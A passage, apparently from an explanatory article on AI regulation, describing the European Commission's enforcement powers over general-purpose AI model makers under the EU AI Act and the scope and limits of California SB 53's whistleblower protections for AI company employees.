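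The European Commission can go further than either state. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, and to test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to a model's source code, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR has never had these powers. But confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code that officials obtain this way, so the public may have to take the Commission's conclusions on trust, though the Commission has the advantage over a company that it does not sell the model.

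A regulator needs some idea of what is missing to ask good questions, and employees are the most likely to know. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks from being punished by their company for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and keep them informed of what happens next.

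This meets part of what the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter asked for. They also wanted employees to be free to tell the public if the other channels failed, but SB 53 doesn't protect someone who takes confidential evidence to a newspaper. Its protection for reporting dangers also leaves out most of a company's engineers, who aren't responsible for safety but may still notice something alarming. An employee who follows the rules will often inform the attorney general but not the public. If the attorney general then takes the company to court, some of the evidence may become public.
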